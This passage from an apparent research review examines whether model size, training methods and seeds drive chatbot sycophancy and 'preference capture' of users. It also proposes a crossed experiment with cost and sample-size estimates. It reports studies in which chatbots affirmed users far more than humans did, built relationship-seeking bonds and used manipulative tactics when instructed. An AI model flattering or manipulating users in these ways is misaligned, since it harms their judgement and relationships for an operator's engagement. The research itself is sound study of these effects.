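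Even when leads are measured in log-odds, the comparison depends on whether they are rescaled. Tuned models gained 7.68 from size and base models gained 2.88, but tuned models' leads also varied 3.9 times as much. Dividing the tuned models' gain by 3.9 gives about 2.0, which is less than the base models' gain. This calculation is rough, because the factor may itself change with size. Unscaled log-odds are right for predicting flips, since a flip depends on whether the actual push exceeds the actual lead, but they may not be right for testing whether size makes a model more confident relative to its usual confidence.

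The choice of questions also affects how important size appears. When De Marez and colleagues offered models money for the wrong answer, tuning gave the right answer a much safer lead on the typical question but reduced the flip rate by only 0.7 points. On close questions, it prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones. In Huang and Zhang's study of frontier models' moral judgements, the effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were divided than on those where it always gave the same answer. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten closest questions and 26 points overall. A test with many questions that are close for small models and easy for large ones would therefore make size look more important.

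### Training methods that change places

Rankings of post-training methods can also depend on size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 chatbots of four sizes on school mathematics problems, using the same software and data for each method. One method was SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for the length of replies and does not compare the model with its starting version. These are the percentages of test problems that the models solved:

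| Further training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO was the worst of these three methods at the smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters, while SFT went from best to worst. Li also trained the largest model with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full training gave almost the same results, so LoRA probably doesn't explain the reversal, but Li had no 7-billion-parameter model trained in full to check this.

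Scoring explains part of the change in ranking. The strict score in the table requires the answer in a set format. Under a more flexible score, SimPO's result at 7 billion parameters drops to 81.0%, behind DPO and two other methods. But SFT still leads DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, by 55.6% to 49.8%, and DPO still leads at 7 billion, by 85.0% to 80.3%.

Li measured problem-solving, not influence on users, so the study can't show which method produces a more flattering or persuasive chatbot. But it gives a reason to doubt that a ranking of methods on one small model will hold for a large one. For instance, Blank and colleagues' comparison of DPO with other preference methods may not apply to models much larger than the one they trained.

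*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) covers a different area, the answers that models give about themselves. On one of its two measures, scores rose slightly with size among base models (a correlation of 0.11) but fell with size among post-trained ones (−0.42). The researchers had not planned to test for this interaction and recommend confirming it on newer models, though it held up in all their checks.

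### Should anyone still report shares?

Li uses the mathematics results to advise developers, ranking size (a difference of about 50 points) above the broad type of training (about 10) and the exact loss function (about 1). But the contribution of size depends heavily on the sizes compared. Without further training, going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters lowered the strict score by 20 points, and going from 3 to 7 billion raised it by 65.

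Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that dividing credit among interacting causes makes no sense. If two men each lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who built more of the wall by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin instead proposed a table of the outcome for every combination of causes, like the one for the four models.

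Lewontin also showed that shares of variance describe a particular sample. If De Marez and colleagues had tested only models above 7 billion parameters, where tuning helped almost every time, tuning would probably have accounted for a larger share of the variance and the interaction for a smaller one. The 63% figure can't be extrapolated to models far larger than 32 billion parameters, which include the chatbots most people use.

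A cause's share of the variation can mislead even when two causes do not interact. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, imagines a farm where fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variation in plant height as breed does. The farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilisers, which adds 3 units of height on average, or the best breed for every plant, which adds 5. The farmer should buy the new breed, because the choice depends on how much difference each available change would make, given everything else about the farm.

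The same is true for the developer. A developer who sells the small tuned model could cut its flip rate by 22 points by making it larger, or by 10 points by undoing the tuning. A developer with the large base model could cut the rate by 12 points by tuning it. Neither could learn the effect of these changes from the Shapley values, which are −11 for size and −1 for tuning. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) makes a related objection to Shapley values in regression, that they average over combinations of predictors nobody has a reason to care about. Here, half of the average comes from a path through the large base model, which few companies would offer as a chatbot.

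The same problem arises in research on AI progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several improvements to language models separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the combined saving was 7.9-fold. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older kind of network, also grew with scale. They calculate that the same series of increasingly large models would show algorithmic progress of 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but none when measured against an ordinary transformer. They infer that limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress, which a fixed split of credit between compute and algorithms would hide.

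Averaged shares can help because people often have to set priorities before they know the details. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used Shapley values because its nonlinear equation allowed no simple split. It credited 60–95% of recent gains to more compute and 5–40% to better algorithms. These ranges are wide and depend on which models are compared, but they still suggest that compute mattered more, which is useful to a government deciding what to monitor.

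Epidemiologists average in the same way. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a study in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. Dust therefore receives 10.0% if smoking comes first, but its share could differ if it comes before smoking. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) applies the average over all orders to the risk factors for stroke. A health ministry that doesn't know which programme it will fund first could reasonably use this average, because removing either cause should prevent some disease.

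That condition matters more than the choice of averaging method. In the table of four models, size contributes either nothing or −22, so a regulator who relied on the average of −11 would get the amount wrong but would not expect a benefit where there was harm. Tuning contributes either +10 or −12, so its average of −1 would mislead a regulator about both small and large models. De Marez and colleagues therefore advise testing the base and tuned versions directly when the model is small, and treating the tuned version as the safer default only above about 7 billion parameters.

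Anyone who wants to assign each factor a single share of the credit therefore needs evidence that the effects at least point the same way, and small studies may not provide it. *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990) showed that the usual tests detect interactions much less readily than main effects. A study of a dozen models could report a neat division between size and post-training only because it had too few models to detect their interaction.

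## Whether tests of models say anything about people's preferences

The 56 models that De Marez and colleagues compared all answered fixed prompts, as did almost every checkpoint in the studies of training. Even if these studies perfectly separated the effects of size and tuning, they would therefore explain only when models change their answers and would not explain changes in people's preferences.

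The dispute is over whether a model's score can stand in for its effect on people.

### Measuring a change against a baseline

To say how far a system has changed someone, a researcher needs to know what that person would have wanted without it. Kanwal and Tran define a system's influence at time t as a distance:

D_t = d(E[P_t | system], E[P_t | baseline]).

P_t is the person's preferences at time t, E is the average over the ways events could unfold, and d measures how far apart the two averages are. If preferences are a list of ratings, d can be the ordinary distance between two lists.

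Suppose a woman's wish to confide in an AI rises from 30 to 45 on a 100-point scale between January and June. If it would have reached 40 anyway because all her friends were starting to use chatbots, only 5 of those 15 points came from her own chatbot.

D_t is a distance, so it doesn't show which way preferences changed and can't identify capture on its own. A chatbot that earns money from engagement might put people off AI altogether, and D_t would be just as large as for an equal shift toward AI. A test of capture needs a signed difference that is positive when preferences change in the direction the objective rewards. Averages can also hide changes. If a chatbot makes half its users want more company and the other half less, the group's average may match the baseline although everyone has changed.

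The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose the average wish to confide in an AI is 30 among people with no chatbot, 38 with a neutral one, 44 with last year's version of a product and 45 with this year's. The influence of this year's version is then 15 points compared with no chatbot, 7 compared with the neutral one and 1 compared with last year's version. A company that compares each release only with the previous one could change its users' preferences a lot over many releases without noticing.

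Real trials face the same choice. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group with no AI, but it can't serve as a baseline for the 0.37-point shift in whom people turn to for advice, because the weekly question was about each person's assigned chatbot and the control group had none. In the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group's cards about food supplements worked unusually well, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups. This may partly explain Gemini's weak results on supplements.

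The case without AI is not always the right standard either. Kanwal and Tran point out that the course a person is already on may be harmful, as in addiction. A chatbot that helped a man lose his desire to gamble would have a large influence by this measure. They suggest that a human tutor may be a better comparison for a teaching program.

They also propose a separate test, reflective endorsement, based on whether a person looking back from their final preferences would rather things had gone differently. The user of the language app described earlier, who now loves Portuguese, probably would not. Her case counts as capture under the working definition, but not under a narrower one that covers only changes people would reject on reflection.

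Endorsement is a difficult test to rely on because people judge a system's influence by preferences it helped to form. After a year of validation, the man who skipped his brother's wedding may be glad that he no longer listens to his friends. People are more likely to approve the more completely a system has changed them. Researchers could also ask people before they start using the system, or after a month away from it, but it isn't obvious that a person's earlier judgment should overrule the later one.

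### What affirming replies do to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested both models and people. The 11 leading models it tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

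Comparing AI with people requires choosing a human baseline. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), concedes that the right baseline depends on whether people treat an AI as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. The original study used strangers with no stake in the quarrel, and friends might affirm more or less than they did.

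Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table shows the effect of affirming replies compared with critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

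| Experiment | People | Felt "in the right" | Willing to repair the relationship | Likely to use the source again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected the first two outcomes. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones.

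This is good evidence that the behaviour measured by sycophancy tests can change people, but it is less clear that the behaviour changed what they wanted. Feeling in the right is a belief about a quarrel, and someone who believes he did nothing wrong has little reason to apologise, even if he values the friendship as much as before. The wish to return to the chatbot best fits the idea of captured preferences, since an operator would profit from it, but people may just have learned which chatbot was pleasant to talk to.

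The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot and found that people became inclined to seek advice from the affirming one early on and remained so for three weeks. It did not reduce the time they spent with others.

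In a separate experiment, the same team let 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot for three turns each, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Many people evidently like validation before they have had much of it from a chatbot. To show that a month with a flattering chatbot changed users' preferences, a study would need to find that they wanted it more than at the start.

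### Changes in values

Few trials measure people's general values rather than their views on one dispute or policy. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas and to complete a standard values questionnaire each time. For the second dilemma only, participants either talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The chatbots were instructed to help people think without recommending anything, and their prompt named no values.

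People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to their obligations to others, than those who had read the list. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or a third to a half of a standard deviation. It had nearly vanished by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

A test for persuasion would probably have flagged little in these chatbots, yet people's answers changed. The study is not evidence of capture, because nothing suggests that the three companies profit from more self-interested users, and the change barely outlasted the conversation.

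Changes can last longer when a chatbot is instructed to cause them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots instructed to shift people's moral judgements. According to Rahman and colleagues, five minutes of conversation changed those judgements for two weeks, while neutral conversations changed nothing. Participants found both kinds of chatbot similarly likeable and convincing, so asking users for their impressions is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot has influenced them.

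### Two years of heavier use

If using AI steadily changes what people want from it, the change should be visible over a longer period. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with people who had described in 2023 how they would like AI to behave. In September 2025, 530 of the original 1,500 took part again, from 52 countries. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

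Participants' stated wishes had hardly changed. When shown their old statements, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half made edits, mostly small ones. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

This counts against a large change in what people say they want from AI, but the 92% makes the evidence look stronger than it is. People easily agree with their own words, and those whose views had changed may have been less inclined to return. Everyone also lived through the same two years of spreading AI, so the study has no baseline. Finally, because the statements describe how an AI should behave, they can miss changes in how people use it, such as someone who still asks for honest answers, as he did in 2023, but spends more of his evenings with a chatbot that flatters him.

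In the same study, the preferences people appeared to have depended on how they were measured. Participants talked to four models side by side. The model they rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most for 72.3% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, matched their stated preferences only about 30–39% of the time. A trial could easily find capture on one of these measures and none on another.

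### Simulated users

Long trials are expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o in the role of each participant, supplied with that person's demographic details, values and wishes for AI. They then compared the order in which the person and the simulator ranked the four models, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / 6.

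C is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and 6 is the total number of pairs. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random rankings give 0 on average.

GPT-4o scored 0.22 when it read the person's real conversations and 0.11 when it held its own conversations. People's own ratings and rankings from the same session agreed at 0.57, so people are not fully consistent either. The simulators did much better on averages, where simulated and human scores for the four models had a correlation of at least 0.98. But four models are very few for a correlation, and one version of the simulation put the top two in the wrong order.

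The simulators also had biases that people lacked. The version that held its own conversations ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time, while human choices were close to even across positions.

The most important comparison for capture is how the two sides of a conversation responded to each other. Kirk and colleagues scored every turn from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behavior, such as claiming shared experiences or trying to build a bond. When a model's score rose by one point, the person's score on the next turn rose by 0.074 on average. When GPT-4o played the user, its score showed no such response (−0.016, not significant), so a researcher who relied on simulated users would have missed this influence.

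Simulated users responded to a model's sycophancy about as much as people did (0.057 in both cases). But the model became more sycophantic when people did (0.151) and less sycophantic when simulated users did (−0.084). The user's and the model's sycophancy therefore reinforced each other in real conversations but not in simulated ones.

GPT-4o given a written profile is a fairly crude simulator, and newer methods may do better. Still, the results limit what simulations of capture can prove, including those by Williams et al. and Krueger et al.

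### When changed users train the next model

A trial that gives people one fixed chatbot also omits the feedback loop in commercial products, where users' ratings help train the next version. If the current version has changed what users like, the next one will learn from their changed tastes.

*PRISM-X* tested part of this loop with real people. The researchers trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the ratings from 2023, and returning participants preferred them to the original in blind comparisons. The trained versions were also more sycophantic (by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale) and more relationship-seeking (by 0.63). Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after adjusting for the length of replies and other traits. Training had amplified traits that people then rewarded again. The study did not test whether the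 new models changed anyone's taste, which would complete the loop.

A simple model shows how much that step could matter. Let w_k be users' taste for validation when they rate version k of a chatbot, and s_k the validation that this version gives once it has learned from them:

s_k = a · w_k

w_{k+1} = w₀ + b · s_k.

Here a is how strongly training follows taste, and b is how strongly exposure changes taste. A one-off trial keeps the first version fixed and finds a shift of ab · w₀. If the changed users go on training new versions, and ab is between 0 and 1, the total shift grows to 1/(1 − ab) times that amount. The trial misses a tenth of the eventual effect when ab is 0.1 and half when ab is 0.5. If ab is 1 or more, the shift keeps growing until something else stops it.

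The loop can also distort comparisons between causes. Suppose one training method follows ratings twice as closely as another, so that ab is 0.6 instead of 0.3. In a one-off trial, it would shift people twice as much, but over many rounds the shift would be three and a half times as large.

There seems to be no published estimate of ab for real users, and ab could be negative. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people tired of the warm ones. If too much validation has the same effect, the loop would correct itself and a one-off trial would overstate the danger. Ratings can also shift in favour of flattery because users who dislike it have left. To tell these cases apart, a company would have to follow the same individuals across versions.

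### Early warning or poor substitute

Developers can test a model before exposing anyone to it, which is the practical argument for such tests. Akbulut and colleagues make this argument about manipulation, and it applies equally to capture, because a month-long trial on users finds harm partly by causing it. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the argument, since a chatbot that affirmed users about as often as commercial products do made people surer of themselves and more eager to return. A test can give early warning without predicting the size of such effects, as long as its scores are generally higher for models that change people more.

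The evidence against even this modest claim comes mainly from Akbulut and colleagues. Telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics did not make it significantly better at changing people's views on policy, and some tactics may have backfired. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing, while those that maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings were more likely to. A test that counts tactics would add all of these together. But the correlations are exploratory, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

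The effect also varied by country. Results for participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, although all three groups talked to the same model. A score that describes only the model cannot reflect these differences. Standard tests can also miss harm to a minority, as they did when Williams and colleagues' models gave harmful advice to only 2% of users.

Sycophancy scores may well be useful as a warning but fail to identify causes. For example, Olmo 3 validated people asking for advice far more often after supervised fine-tuning. Concluding that this stage contributes to capture, and by how much, requires assuming that each extra point of validation affects people equally, whatever produced it. But a prompt might make a model validate everyone a little, while fine-tuning might make it validate a few people on the subjects where they are most easily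 swayed, and the average score could be the same in both cases.

Researchers could check that assumption by giving people several versions of a model, measuring how far their wants shift against a shared baseline, and fitting

shift = c + k · score + m · factor,

where the score comes from a model-side test and the factor records how the versions differ, for example whether they have been through preference optimisation. If k were clearly positive, and m were close to zero with little uncertainty for architecture, scale, training and objective alike, the checkpoint studies would be good evidence about capture. If k were positive but m were large, the scores could warn of capture but would misjudge its causes. If k were close to zero, they would not even be a warning. The result most damaging to model-side tests would be two versions with equal scores, one of which left people's wants alone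 while the other changed them.

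## What must be held fixed, and an experiment that would do it

Giving people several versions of a model can show whether a factor causes capture only if the versions don't differ in any other way that matters. Even researchers who control all of training can't fully ensure this, because repeating the same training recipe with a different random seed produces a different model. The seed sets the network's starting parameters and the order in which it reads its training text. Most of the evidence on architecture, size and training comes from one run per condition, so a chance difference between runs could be mistaken for the effect of the factor under study.

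### Chance differences between runs

To measure these differences, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine new training runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard tests was much the same across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size whose loss had jumped during training. The individual answers varied far more. The researchers compared runs with Cohen's kappa,

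κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training. If two runs would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Two models can therefore share a recipe and an average score and still give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

Some differences between models appear only after post-training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities, using examples in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. On test questions that mixed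 the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Pretraining loss was a poor guide to which models did well, since only 2 of the 15 best were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

The city task is artificial and the networks were tiny, but Yang and Park also worked with different seeds of two real language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. When they copied a strong run's internal representations into a weak one, the weak one later learned a two-step reasoning task better. So a researcher who finds that post-training changes a large model more than a small one may have found an interaction between scale and post-training, or may have happened to use an unusual base model.

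Post-training also adds randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, and changing the seed affected the results more than any change it tried to the data or recipe. The share of replies that never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%, although every run reasoned entirely in Greek. The amount of noise also depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used three seeds for each of five post-training routes on three base models. The typical spread in its agreement score for political party ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, and DPO had the smallest spread on all three models. A gap that would be convincing between two DPO models might therefore be seed noise between two models trained another way.

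Results may vary less between runs when models are larger. Two studies tested starting pretraining with a short stage on an artificial language, such as strings of matched brackets. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran identical set-ups three times, and some that helped 154-million-parameter models in one run hurt them in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found a gain of between 1.7 and 1.9 points for all three seeds at 3 billion parameters. However, the studies differed in more than model size, and the second result is an average over many tests, a kind of measure that also barely varied in *PolyPythias*.

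Researchers can also believe they have measured this variation when they have not. Li found that a bug in common training software caused it to ignore the seed, so supposed repeats were exact copies. With the bug fixed, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for DPO at 3 billion parameters. Li did not repeat the runs at 7 billion, where SimPO went from the worst method to the best. Its lead of 9.4 points over SFT is probably too large to be luck, but nobody has checked. Smaller leads deserve less trust. Li compared 19 variants with ordinary DPO, using five seeds each, and the best was ahead by 4.1 points, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

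By this standard, the result of Blank and colleagues' label-swapping experiment is secure, because sycophancy almost disappeared, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found an average rise of 4.2 points in four comparisons after preference optimisation. That result is less secure, because each developer ran its recipe only once.

### Few families, and small models copied from large ones

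Testing more of the models that companies have already released adds less evidence than it seems to, because so many of them are related. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family alone. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that related models tend to have similar traits. Some relationships can be detected only from the models' weights. For example, the statistical tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) show that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not trained independently of Meta's Llama 2.

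Survey statisticians have a formula for what related observations are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models, m the number per family and ρ the correlation between relatives. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 models from six families. If ρ were 0.3, those models would carry about as much information as 16 unrelated ones. Their regression adjusted for each family's average, which removes part of the problem. But if size or tuning works differently in each family, the study has six observations of that effect, however many models it includes. One useful check, which *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) applies to a different question, is to calculate a correlation within each family as well as across all the models.

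Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added 6.6 points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for shared developer and architecture, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text.

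Size comparisons are also complicated by the fact that developers often make small models from large ones. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba post-trained six smaller models, of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distillation from models of 32 and 235 billion. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a more thorough version, in which Mistral removed layers and connections from an existing model and trained the rest to reproduce the original's predictions.

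A comparison across such a family compares distilled models with their teacher. The effect of size could look too small because the distilled models have copied the teacher's habits, or too large if they have copied its confident manner without the knowledge behind it. Qwen 3 was one of the six families that De Marez and colleagues tested. Among the models above 4 billion parameters, tuning made only Qwen3-14B easier to sway, and that model is distilled. This may be a coincidence, and their data can't show whether it is.

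### Same settings or best settings

Researchers who train their own models avoid these links within model families, but they have to choose the training settings. Using the same settings for every model often makes the comparison unfair.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, showed why optimisers, the rules that turn errors into adjustments of the parameters, should be tuned separately before they are compared. Several new optimisers had a reputation for training models twice as fast as the standard one, AdamW. They found that changing AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed in a commonly used recipe. After they tuned every optimiser, the best was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Using the same settings for every optimiser would have made the comparison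 misleading, because even similar optimisers need different ones. For example, the best value of weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion.

Architectures also differ in how sensitive they are to the learning rate. In over 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, gave networks a list such as "A 6 I 9 C 7" and asked for the number that followed a given letter. Transformers learned this over a wide range of learning rates, but Mamba learned it only within a narrow one. An earlier study had skipped that range, so Mamba had appeared unable to learn the task. An experimenter who tuned a transformer and reused its settings for Mamba could likewise attribute a difference in sycophancy to architecture when poor tuning caused it.

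Changing a model's size can also change its best training settings. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the best learning rate shifted by a factor of 3 to 10 as networks became wider, for every architecture tested under the standard scheme. An alternative, μP, which rescales the settings with width, kept the best learning rate the same for all six hybrids in one comparison.

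Comparing architectures at the same settings shows what would happen if a company put a new architecture into its existing recipe and changed nothing else. Comparing each at its best settings shows what the architecture does when someone trains it well. This second comparison is more relevant to the chatbots people will meet, because companies do tune their models. However, engineers usually choose the settings that predict text best, and nobody knows whether those settings also affect how readily a model flatters. The same choice arises in post-training studies. Li used one learning rate for all sizes, so SimPO's rise at 7 billion parameters may partly mean that this rate suited it better at that size.

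### The test is part of the conditions

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, for example on which had "better vibes". They chose either with no other task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task significantly changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output.

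In a second experiment, on how models value outcomes such as lives saved or money gained, the bare question, which researchers often treat as neutral, produced the second most unusual rankings of the five contexts, after the Reddit post. Context also affected some models more than others, with significant changes in 15 of 60 country comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B and 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two chatbots could therefore look equally sycophantic on a bare question but very different when helping someone write an angry post about a neighbour. A study of capture should test models in several contexts and report the results for each separately. In the trial with people, the interface and the range of topics should be the same for everyone.

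### Twelve pretraining runs and forty-eight conditions

To separate all four candidate causes, an experiment has to include every combination of them. The smallest version gives each cause two levels and repeats the pretraining with three seeds:

| Factor | Levels | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, hybrid | 2 |
| Size | 1 billion, 7 billion parameters | 4 |
| Seed | Three for each combination | 12 pretraining runs |
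| Post-training | Preference labels for approval, for accuracy | 24 checkpoints |
| Prompted objective | Return visits, good advice | 48 conditions |

The hybrid could follow the Olmo design. Every model would train on the same text with the same tokeniser, and each seed would set one text order, used for both architectures. No model would be distilled from another.

All 12 base models would then go through the same supervised fine-tuning. For preference optimisation, each model would be split into two copies, trained on the same pairs of replies but with different labels. One set of labels would mark the reply that users liked more, and the other would mark the more accurate reply. Blank and colleagues' experiment shows how much effect labels alone can have.

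In use, one prompt would instruct the model to get the person to come back as often as possible, and the other to give the advice that serves the person best. Most studies so far have varied either the reward in training or the goal in the prompt. This experiment would vary both, testing a model trained for approval and a model trained for accuracy with each prompt, so the effect of training could be separated from the effect of the prompt.

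The cost follows from the formula C = 6ND. At 100 training tokens per parameter, a small run takes

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations,

and a large one takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²².

The formula applies to the transformer, and at matched compute the hybrid gets the same budget. Six runs of each size take about 1.8 × 10²³ operations in total. That is less than the 2.6 × 10²³ that Merrill and colleagues estimate for either of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models alone, because those models were trained on about 6 trillion tokens instead of 0.7 trillion. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 sustains in training, the runs would take 125,000 processor-hours, or about ten days on 512 processors.

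Tuning by trying five learning rates for each architecture, in shorter runs of 20 tokens per parameter, would add about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations at the small size and 5.9 × 10²² at the large one, a third of the main compute budget. A scheme like μP might save most of that if it works as well at this size as it did in small hybrids.

Ten more small runs would add only 3% to the pretraining compute, since the large runs take 98% of it. The extra runs would be worth having because results at the small size can depend on the random seed. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, nearly the size of the small runs here, the seed alone can move test accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Allen-Zhu concludes that many comparisons of architectures at that scale are unreliable, and prefers artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. Such tasks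 work for reasoning or memory, but none can stand in for a change in what a person wants.

The researchers should also plan their checkpoints before training. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a mid-run checkpoint is a poor guide to a finished model. In their smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero at five points in each run, which gave them a finished model at each point. Doing the same here would allow comparisons at equal loss as well as at equal compute.

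### How many people

Suppose the main outcome is how much people want to take personal problems to an AI, on a scale from 0 to 100, after a month with one of these models. For a comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ the difference the study should be able to detect. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With σ = 20 and δ = 1.5, n is about 2,800, or 5,600 people in total.

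A difference of 1.5 points is small next to the 5.83 points between warm and cold chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But that trial varied one trait directly, and model size may have a subtler effect. In the persuasion experiments, the Llama models gained about 2 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, going from 1 to 7 billion parameters would add about 1.7 points.

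The crossed design uses people efficiently because each person's data are used in every comparison. Half of the 5,600 people would talk to a transformer and half to a hybrid, and the same people would also divide evenly by model size, post-training and prompt. Leaving aside differences between training runs, about 117 people per condition would be enough to estimate all four main effects.

The interaction between model size and post-training is a difference between two differences, so it combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the people. Its variance is four times as large as that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of 1.5 points takes four times the total sample, about 22,300 people. Detecting an interaction of the same size among three causes would take about 89,000.

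A sample of 22,300 would be eleven times the 2,028 people Kirk and colleagues enrolled in their month-long trial. If people also answered the same question before the trial, and their two answers correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer would roughly halve the number of people needed. Looking only for interactions of 3 points or more would divide the number by four.

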